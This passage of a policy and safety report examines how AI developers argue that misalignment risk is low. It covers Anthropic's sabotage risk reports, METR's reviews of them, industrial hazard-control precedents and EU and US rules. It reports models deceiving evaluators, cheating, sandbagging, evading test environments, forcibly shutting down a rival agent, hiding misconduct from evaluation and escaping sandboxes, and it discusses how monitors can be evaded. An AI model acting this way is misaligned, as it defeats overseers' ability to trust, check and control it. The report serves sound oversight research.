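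Anthropic gave several reasons for a low *p*. People had used the previous model, Opus 4.5, so widely that Anthropic would have expected warning signs if the model had been pursuing dangerous goals. Anthropic also considered its training tasks too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. The models its researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned were usually inconsistent or quick to confess. In one case the team needed intensive extra training to stop a model from readily admitting its hidden objective.

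Anthropic considered none of the claims about goals sufficient by itself. It also thought its case was weaker for *context-dependent misalignment*, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal only in some situations. Tests can find it only if they include those situations, so Anthropic relied on safeguards to manage the remaining risk.

### METR's review in March

METR reviewed two versions of the report. This account follows its second review, which covered the 3 March version. METR's reviewers read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. They also read a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions.

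METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the report's overall verdict that the risk is "very low but not negligible". It also agrees with three of the four claims, though it finds significant problems in the argument for limits on opaque reasoning and planning. It rates the fourth claim, the model's inability to undermine the assessment, as "Uncertain".

METR had two main reasons for doubt. The first concerned the strength of the alignment evidence. The assessment had not caught some clearly misaligned behaviour by Opus 4.6, such as cheating, so METR thought the assessment might have missed other things too. Many of the tests also used artificial scenarios, which METR expected models could recognise. In terms of the formula, METR doubted that *m* was as small as Anthropic believed.

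The other reason was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence on the limits of the model's ability to work alone was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not trust to detect new abilities. Anthropic had also not used strong elicitation, such as fine-tuning, to test how well the model could conceal its reasoning. Weak elicitation matters more here than usual because the other claims depend on the claims about what the model cannot do.

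METR also questioned the inference from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. After learning more from Anthropic about the changes in scale and training, it thought the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's good record to be much evidence about Opus 4.6. It classed this as a minor issue.

METR wrote that it would have been less confident in the verdict if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that a clean record would be insufficient evidence if a misaligned model avoided acting, or acted only in ways that nobody would notice for months. But it thought that a current model was very unlikely to develop such a strategy without earlier failures revealing it.

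Anthropic's private answers resolved some of METR's objections but raised a new one. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 did much better than earlier models on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

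METR also pointed out an assumption that Anthropic had not listed. One danger Anthropic considered was sabotage inside another AI developer that uses Claude. If such a company used the model on a large scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's, the argument for low risk would be much weaker, because the last factor in the product depends on who is running the model.

Some of the checks were also less independent than they looked. Anthropic had Opus 4.5 score its training tasks on whether they might encourage power-seeking, and no task scored above 18 out of 100. The scan failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks, and Anthropic's staff gave those a basic check. Opus 4.5 also graded most of the tests of whether Opus 4.6 would overlook misconduct by another copy of itself. If the two models shared a blind spot, Opus 4.5 could miss the same misconduct that Opus 4.6 overlooked.

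### Eight claims in August

In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would need to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. The August report, which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2, raises the rating to "low". The report's argument has eight claims.

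| | What the claim is about | Anthropic's judgement | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Inability |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Propensity |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | Propensity |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in certain contexts | Low | Propensity |
| 5 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Safeguard |
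| 6 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Safeguard |
| 7 | Whether Anthropic has considered the right threats | Sufficient | None; it concerns whether the other claims are complete |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody builds in on purpose | Low | Mixed; it concerns people as well as the model |

Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to undermine the measures used to oversee it. In February, Anthropic put its inability claims third and fourth. The inability claim now comes first, which makes sense because claims 2 to 6 all become weaker if it is false.

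Claims 2 to 6 amount to a sum of three products, one for each sort of misalignment. Anthropic has already seen known misalignment, so it cannot argue that the problem is unlikely to exist. It argues that the expected harm is low (claim 2) and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe (claim 5). Claims 3 and 6 cover unknown pervasive misalignment, and claims 4 and 5 cover the context-dependent sort. Claim 5 appears in two of the three products, so both get larger if the monitoring is worse than Anthropic thinks.

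Claim 5 is also less uniform than its label suggests. Anthropic considers three groups of threats from internal use likely to be mitigated. It thinks catastrophic harm is less likely to arise from external use, where customers run the model, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it does.

Claim 3 has four supporting claims, none as strong as "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each support the judgement that severe hidden misalignment is "unlikely". Experience with deliberately bad training processes and an examination of how Anthropic trained these models each support only "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. If Anthropic's models had learned to hide their aims, the clean record of the earlier models and the clean assessment of the new ones would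 both be misleading.

### Why the rating rose

ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) attributes the rise in Anthropic's risk rating from "very low" to "low" to more than one factor, including the model's behaviour. In tests, Mythos 5 misled users or evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of its test environment. In one experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and ratings. Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent by force, and the researchers also saw it hide its own bad behaviour from the evaluation and make another agent's rating worse.

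Others concern ability. ITmedia reports that results from hacking evaluations contributed to the change. Anthropic withheld some of the details, but expressed more concern than before that a model might exploit permissions it finds in its environment or make its actions harder for monitors to see. This affects two factors, because a model that is better at hiding its actions is harder to assess and harder to stop.

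These tests put the model in extreme situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it would act this way at work. Anthropic also thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the new rating is a small change of judgement, not a finding that the models had become dangerous.

Another rating in the same report got worse for a different reason. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from existing chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with its models between May 2025 and April 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) puts the number of those conversations at 133 million. The models had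 not changed, but their trained refusals were the only protection left from the models' side in those conversations. A red team's measurement of how hard a classifier is to beat doesn't apply to conversations where the classifier is off.

### The October review and what reviewers can see

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. METR reached a similar verdict in March, when it accepted the conclusion but found parts of the reasoning weak.

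However, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In March, METR had changed its mind on several points because of Anthropic's answers to its questions, including the one that revealed the faulty experiments. A reviewer who works from the report alone is less likely to find such errors. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by how much Anthropic disclosed, but only on the presumption that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

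Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to small changes in wording and clarity but did not change their conclusions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and let it use them for free.

Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, except for user data, legal material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories.

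Reviewers will also need to keep up with new models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, so both are newer than the models the August argument focuses on. That argument relies partly on earlier Anthropic models having turned out well, and METR had already doubted in March that this kind of evidence could carry over from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

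## Which kind of claim to prefer: lessons from industrial safety

A developer can often choose which of the three claims to work towards. It can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model, train the model not to use it, or build safeguards around the model, but it may not have the time or money to do all three thoroughly. Safety engineers in factories and chemical plants have faced a similar choice for decades. They prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they put barriers around it, and they rely on people's care only for the danger that remains.

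### What you don't have can't leak

In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England. It inspired Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, to argue that the best protection against a dangerous material was not to have it. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), he made the case in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He wanted companies to eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. *Chemical Engineers Who Changed the World* (tce, 2012) describes this as contrary to the conventional thinking of the time, which centred on safety devices.

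The 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a leak of toxic gas killed thousands of people, shows what Kletz meant. The plant stored large amounts of methyl isocyanate, a chemical it made on the way to its final product. Storing it was "convenient but nonessential", according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*. If the plant had used the chemical as soon as it was made, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank.

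Engineers now call this approach *inherently safer design*. AIChE lists four ways to do it: substitution, simplification, moderation and minimisation. Using up the methyl isocyanate straight away would have been minimisation. AIChE also gives much older examples, such as building a village on high ground instead of behind a flood wall. Another is Alfred Nobel's dynamite, which made nitroglycerine safer to handle by absorbing it into an inert material. Dynamite still explodes, so a design can be "inherently safer" without removing the hazard completely.

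### The hierarchy of controls and ISO 12100

For workplaces in general, the American institute for occupational safety, NIOSH, ranks protective measures in five levels. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* gives them in order of preference:

1. **Elimination** removes the hazard, for example by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
2. **Substitution** replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink.
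3. **Engineering controls** keep the hazard away from workers, using barriers or ventilation.
4. **Administrative controls** change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on who may enter an area.
5. **Personal protective equipment** includes gloves, hard hats and respirators.

The first three levels rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction". Administrative controls and protective equipment need constant effort from workers and supervisors, and even rare lapses become likely over time. If a worker puts on a respirator correctly 999 times out of 1,000, the chance of getting through 1,000 shifts without a mistake is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 percent. If the factory stops using the toxic chemical, workers no longer need respirators to protect them from it.

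ISO 12100, the international standard for machine designers, has a shorter list: safe design first, then guards and other protective devices, then information for users, such as warnings. In a draft revision, ISO (2025) explains that measures inherent to a machine are likely to remain effective, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be defeated" and users may not follow instructions. Safe design is also the only step that can eliminate a hazard. ISO's members voted that draft down, and the 2010 edition was still current in September 2026, according to Certifico, an Italian safety publisher. Both versions put the three steps in the same order.

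### Objections to the ranking

Safety bodies acknowledge that the ranking has limits. Elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process, and a substitute can bring new risks. CDC advises considering both measures at the design stage, when they may be the simplest and cheapest options, and comparing the risks of a substitute with those of the original. ISO tells designers to check after each step whether a protective measure has introduced a new hazard.

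Effectiveness is also only one reason to choose a measure. *Hazard Prevention and Control*, guidance from the American workplace regulator OSHA, shows the same five levels but tells employers to consider feasibility and permanence too. Even if feasibility can override the ranking, the ranking still determines which question people ask first. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls*, for example, discusses an injury at a sampling station and asks whether anyone had considered if the worker needed to take the sample at all.

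A deeper objection comes from *system safety*, a field that the engineer Nancy Leveson helped to shape. Drawing on her work, Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that safety is a property of a whole system, including its technical parts, people and institutions. On this view, ranking measures one hazard at a time can miss dangers that come from how the parts interact. Eliminating hazards is still compatible with this view. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which also starts from system safety, criticises the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, which treats failures of protective layers as random. It still recommends designing systems so that points of hazard do not exist, and argues that AI research gives this too little attention.

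### Where the AI claims fit

Most of the hierarchy has a rough equivalent in AI.

| Level | Closest AI measure | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | A model that never gained the dangerous ability, which is the aim of data filtering | Inability |
| Substitution | A weaker or narrower model in place of a more dangerous one | Inability, for the model that does the work |
| Engineering controls | Classifiers and sandboxes | Safeguard |
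| Administrative controls | Identity checks, usage rules and staff who respond to alerts | Safeguard |
| Personal protective equipment | Precautions by possible victims, such as repairing software flaws quickly | None, because the claim is no longer about the developer's system |

Real services combine several levels of control. An older model substitutes for Fable 5.1, but only on requests that the classifiers flag. Engineering controls also need people to switch them on, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers showed.

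Propensity has no obvious place in the table, because a tank of chemicals has no behaviour of its own. Refusal training leaves the hazard in place, so it is not safe design, even though it is part of the model. In an open-weight model, it also fits poorly among engineering controls. According to CDC, the best engineering controls prevent users from modifying them, and nothing prevents users from modifying an open-weight model's refusals.

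Refusal training also resembles training a worker, which is an administrative control. ISO warns designers that skill and training are less reliable than proven technical measures, and that they are no substitute for safe design or guards where those are practicable. The comparison is imperfect, since a company can run millions of tests on a model but not on a new employee. Still, a good record is weak evidence in both cases. ISO tells designers not to presume that the risk is low because a machine has had no accidents, whereas METR counted a few weeks without major incidents in favour of Opus 4.6.

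The draft of ISO 12100 treats AI behaviour as a source of danger, adding "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI to a list of reasons a machine might malfunction, alongside design errors and power failures.

### How AI researchers have used the precedents

Researchers applied safe design to machine learning well before the current language models. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates the principle with an airship, whose designer can leave out the hydrogen or keep it and add equipment to stop it igniting. The paper's equivalent of leaving out the hydrogen is to use models that people can interpret and to exclude features that don't cause the outcome. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) adds that explaining an opaque model afterwards doesn't count as safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. Both papers are concerned with bad predictions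 on unfamiliar data, so they have little to do with a model that is dangerous because it is good at something.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the order to current systems. It starts from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general safety guide that ISO 12100 takes into account, and arranges AI measures by the level at which they act. Measures on the training data come first because they resemble inherently safe design. Engineering controls on the model, including fine-tuning and unlearning, come next, followed by monitoring and filters around the model, and finally documentation and incident reports.

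Grouping unlearning with fine-tuning fits the evidence that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Ziosi and colleagues also note that filtering may work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, which is a reason to doubt their own ranking. Removing a chemical from a factory reliably removes the danger from that chemical, but a developer can't assume in advance that a measure applied to the data will be the most effective.

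Training that changes a model's behaviour is hard to classify as either eliminating hazards or reducing risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, under the elimination of hazards, though it acknowledges that jailbreaks remain possible. It puts *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it acts, under the reduction of risk. It cites a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research in which this training cut scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Both methods change how a model behaves and can leave its abilities intact, so "reduction" describes both better.

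Other researchers avoid ranking the measures. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide them into controls on data, on learning and on the finished system. They argue that each has its own weaknesses and that developers should use all three. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates measures that limit what a model can do from measures that shape how it responds. This is close to the distinction between inability and propensity, and it avoids treating trained refusal as if it removed a hazard.

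### The case for preferring inability

The strongest reason to put inability first is that a model that lacks an ability still lacks it in a stolen or published copy, where most safeguards are gone. ISO applies the same reasoning to machines.

Guards also annoy people, and ISO asks designers to consider whether users have an incentive to defeat them, for example because they slow production or get in the way of a task. Anthropic's broad filters gave customers a similar incentive to switch to other models.

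ISO's ranking, however, mostly reflects experience with accidents and workers in a hurry, and its risk assessments leave out illegal misuse, apart from attacks on a machine's computer systems. Someone trying to get a weapon recipe out of a chatbot is more determined, which makes safeguards less reliable than in a factory. But such a person may also try to restore a hazard that has been removed. Few factory workers would bring a banned solvent back into the building, whereas an attacker with a filtered model's weights may be able to train the model on the missing material cheaply.

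### When the product needs the hazard

Kletz's advice was easiest to follow at Bhopal because the stored chemical was not essential. A nuclear plant, however, cannot work without radioactive material, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives as an example of a risk that engineers can reduce but never remove.

Hacking ability is closer to the nuclear fuel than to the stored chemical, because a model that can't find flaws in software can't help programmers fix them. Much of biology has the same problem, as Wybitul (2025) explains in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. The same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, so a system that judges only the request will refuse some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. Wybitul proposes using a classifier to sort the model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and showing users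 an answer only if their verified credentials match its category. Checking credentials is an administrative control, near the bottom of the hierarchy, but it may suit this problem better than elimination.

*embedding safety in ml development*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that removing either an AI system's power to pursue goals or its influence on the world would be enough for safety. The post also argues that this is probably impossible in practice, because strong systems are more useful than weak ones and companies will keep building them.

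Kletz's distinction still helps, because the answer differs from one ability to another. A customer-service chatbot doesn't need knowledge of how to culture viruses, and its developer can remove that knowledge with little effect on customers. A model for vaccine researchers probably does need it.

### When the developer cannot prove the hazard is gone

A plant manager can check that a tank is empty, but nobody can inspect a model's weights and list all the knowledge they contain. Many methods for removing an ability only suppress it, as Siddiqui and colleagues also argue. A developer who reports a suppressed ability as absent is making a false claim, because the model still has the ability.

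The hierarchy compares a hazard that is really gone with one behind a guard. Developers may know only that a hazard is probably gone or that a guard usually works, so which option is safer depends on the numbers. Suppose one developer is 90 percent sure that its model can't help with an attack, and so uses no safeguards. A rival's model can certainly help, but its safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts. For simplicity, assume neither model refuses.

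| | Expected share of attempts that get help | The same, with a 10% chance that the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| Inability claim, 90% likely to be true | 10% | 10% |
| Safeguards that stop 95% of attempts | 5% | 14.5% |
| Both, if their failures are independent | 0.5% | 1.45% |

The safeguards are better without theft, and remain better until the chance of a leak passes about 5 percent. The 10 percent in the top row also doesn't show that a false inability claim fails for every attempt at once, while the safeguards let through one attempt in twenty. Using both works much better than using either alone. ISO also intends its steps to be combined, with guards covering the risk that remains after safe design.

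So the strength of the evidence for a claim matters as much as the claim's rank. A well-tested safeguard on a hosted model can be worth more than an inability claim that rests on a few weak tests. The ranking holds much more firmly for an open-weight model, because publishing the weights is equivalent to a guaranteed leak.

### When general ability brings the hazard back

Siddiqui and colleagues warn that filtering training data has to catch nearly all the material that teaches an ability, and that a model may work out harmful information from harmless data. If the ability survives, the developer has to train the model again. Claude Opus 5 became a capable hacker without deliberate training on cybersecurity tasks, which is part of why researchers expect safety cases to rely less on inability as models improve.

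The hazard can also return from outside the model, through fine-tuning, text in the prompt or a connected search engine, so Dobbe's point about whole systems applies. Leaving out the search engine would be safe design for the service. But a thief could connect one to a stolen copy of the model, so the developer could make only a safeguard claim about theft.

Once a factory stops buying a solvent, it can rely on the solvent staying out of its pipes. An ability that an AI system lacks may still appear when its developer trains a stronger model or connects a new tool, so the developer needs to repeat its tests of inability after each such change.

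## What laws and company policies require for each kind

Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for advanced AI must update their safety report on a model if new tools or further training seriously weaken their reasons for releasing it. California and New York have their own laws, and the largest companies have written their own policies. In nearly all of these rules, a model's capability determines when stronger duties begin, and developers are expected to respond with safeguards. The rules are much less specific about how a model tends to behave.

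### What brings a model under the EU rules

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, on developers of models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are basic calculations.

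The European Commission's *Recital 111* states that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. A model that could help with a weapon at release can still do so three years later, but by then it may no longer be among the most advanced.

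The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to the recital, these include the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. These criteria cover what a model can do and how many people it reaches, but not how often it misbehaves.

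Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, requires developers to evaluate the model by methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources", report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyberattack. The article doesn't require them to separate evidence that a model lacks an ability from evidence that it refuses to use one. They can comply by following an approved code of practice or by showing the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

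### Three sources of risk in the Code of Practice

The code is far more detailed than the Act. Independent experts drafted the code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Commission published in July 2025. They assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

The Future of Life Institute's copy of the official English *Safety & Security Chapter* lists possible sources of systemic risk in three groups.

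- **Capabilities** (14 entries) include hacking, helping to acquire weapons, evading human oversight and recognising an evaluation.
- **Propensities** (10 entries) include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, collusion with other AI systems and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals.
- **Affordances and other sources** (13 entries) concern the model's set-up and surroundings, such as its tools, its release strategy and the level of human oversight.

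The first two groups correspond to inability and propensity claims. The chapter covers safeguards elsewhere, as mitigations, but the third group includes some of their weaknesses, such as "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and vulnerability to theft of the model. So if someone can easily train away a model's refusals, the Code treats this as an affordance, even though the refusals themselves are behaviour.

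Developers must therefore look for sources of risk beyond capabilities, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. But the Code gives propensity less weight when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. To decide this, they must sort each risk into tiers, which "are defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities". The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

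This matters most for loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Code attributes loss of control to causes such as misalignment, deception and power-seeking, which are at least partly behavioural. Developers must use tiers for these four risks, though they may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. A signatory could therefore define every tier for loss of control by what the model can do, such as copying itself, without limiting how often it tries.

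Developers must also leave a safety margin when they apply the tiers. Under the Code, this margin should allow for factors such as later improvements in capability, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and mitigations that someone bypasses or disables.

### What the tests must cover

The Code requires capability testers to use the best available methods to draw out what a model can do and reduce the risk of sandbagging. Testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers in their risk scenarios. They also need access to the version of the model with the fewest mitigations, such as a helpful-only model, and enough engineering support to fix "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Following these rules should keep a developer from mistaking refusal for inability.

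Developers must also test mitigations, including against fine-tuning or jailbreaking attacks. The more a release decision depends on a mitigation, the more thorough the tests must be.

Developers may have to evaluate propensity, but there is no equivalent list of what a good test of behaviour involves. The general rules on rigour help, since they require developers to show that results hold outside the test environment. This is sensible for tests of behaviour, but the Code doesn't specify how closely a test must resemble real use.

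The Code also treats these claims differently when a new model resembles an earlier one. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. For capability, the developer must show this with benchmarks on which the new model scores no higher, apart from increases too small to matter. For propensity and mitigations, the main condition is that there are no *known* differences that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A developer may know of no such differences because it has not looked hard for changes in behaviour, though the Code does require a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information.

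### What the regulator and the public see

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report describes the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, the topics it should refuse, and the mitigations and their limits. It must justify the release and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation.

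The Code's most useful requirement for sorting safety claims is a comparison of the risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited". This prevents a developer from presenting only the protected service. But the Code counts refusal training as a mitigation, alongside filters, vetted access and the filtering of training data. If a developer rates the risk as high for the fully elicited model and low with mitigations, the difference could come mostly from refusals or mostly from a classifier, and the AI Office would have to work out which from the rest of the report.

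The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and mitigations at a high level, and the company may remove commercially sensitive information. The public may therefore know that a company rates a risk as acceptable without learning how much that rating depends on the model's behaviour.

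Independent evaluators get more access than the public. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest mitigations. Evaluators with all three can test the model's abilities separately from its behaviour. They can normally publish their findings after a delay of at most 30 business days.

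### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand documents, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

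The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. The detailed rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The official text on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to specify the technical means and time limit when it demands access. If the Commission obtained a version without refusals or filters, it could check a claim of inability directly instead of relying on the developer's tests.

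According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had reported them by the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

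Mondaq describes one set of questions about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another about copyright and training data. More than 30 companies received requests, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, so they have good reason to be careful with words such as "cannot". But the Act treats the answers as confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with public statements.

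The harder test concerns the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations during internal evaluations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating both companies and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

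The Act exempts some research, and these incidents happened during testing, but Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code gives some support to this broad reading of the Act, since its signatories accept that they should assess risks during development as well as after release. If the Commission agrees, developers will need evidence about how their models behave, and how well their sandboxes contain them, before they have a product to sell.

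### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must each publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply mitigations based on their assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

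The law addresses model behaviour mainly through its rules on internal use and incidents. A developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. Developers must also report to the state if a model deceives them to escape their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to draw out such behaviour. They don't have to measure how often a model misbehaves.

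The public can read the framework and a summary of the risk assessment for each new model, while the state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from internal use. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could affect a company that writes "cannot" after testing only a model that refuses, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

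New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely resembles the California law, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident.

### Company policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes furthest in separating ability from protection. Under the April 2025 version, staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the company's leaders, who decide. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development as well. The public sees the results mainly through system cards.

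However, the two reports don't correspond to the three kinds of claim. The framework's possible safeguards against a misaligned model include monitoring and evidence that the model follows instructions and applies human values, so a propensity claim would go in the Safeguards Report. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without attaching the High and Critical thresholds. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework.

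Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, so a dangerous capability now has fewer automatic consequences. The policy relies instead on published risk reports that combine claims about ability, behaviour and mitigations into one argument. This lets Anthropic rely more on claims about behaviour than the other policies allow, but it expresses the results as judgements such as "very unlikely", which are hard for an outsider to test.

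Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further mitigations. The September 2025 version covers biological and other weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the case for its safety before release. The framework's approach to misalignment is exploratory and also based on capability. Google assesses whether a model can reason about its situation and act stealthily well enough to undermine human control. One proposed response is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Google can therefore start monitoring a model without first establishing that it would try to escape control.

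| Instrument | Capability | Behaviour | Mitigations | Are the answers kept apart? | Who sees them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Triggers the duties and defines the risk tiers | A listed source of risk, optional in the tiers | Developers must test them under attack | Partly: risk with and without mitigations, but refusals count as a mitigation | AI Office in full; public in summary |
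| California's SB 53 | Developer sets and publishes thresholds | Oversight evasion in internal use; some incidents | Developer explains how it applies them | No separate reports required | Public; state office for internal use and incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | No separate reports required | Public and state |
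| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | High and Critical thresholds | Mostly evidence for safeguards; some research categories | Required at each threshold | Yes, in two reports, but behaviour goes with safeguards | Internal reviewers; public through system cards |
| Anthropic's policy (version 3) | Thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 | Separate claims in risk reports | Separate claims in risk reports | Separate claims, one overall rating | Public, with some redactions; some outside reviewers |
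| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Critical Capability Levels | Approached through the ability to undermine control | Required when a model reaches a level | Partly: levels first, then a safety review | Mainly internal reviewers; public through model reports |

### Why behaviour has the fewest rules

Capability is a good trigger for the duties because, as under Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb, a developer can't escape them by pointing to good behaviour. A limit on behaviour would also be hard to enforce. The EU's tiers must be measurable, but a measured propensity can change when the test changes slightly, as peralice found with Fable 5.2. If the law allowed a model to misbehave in no more than 10 percent of tests, a developer could pass by using tests that the model recognises as tests.

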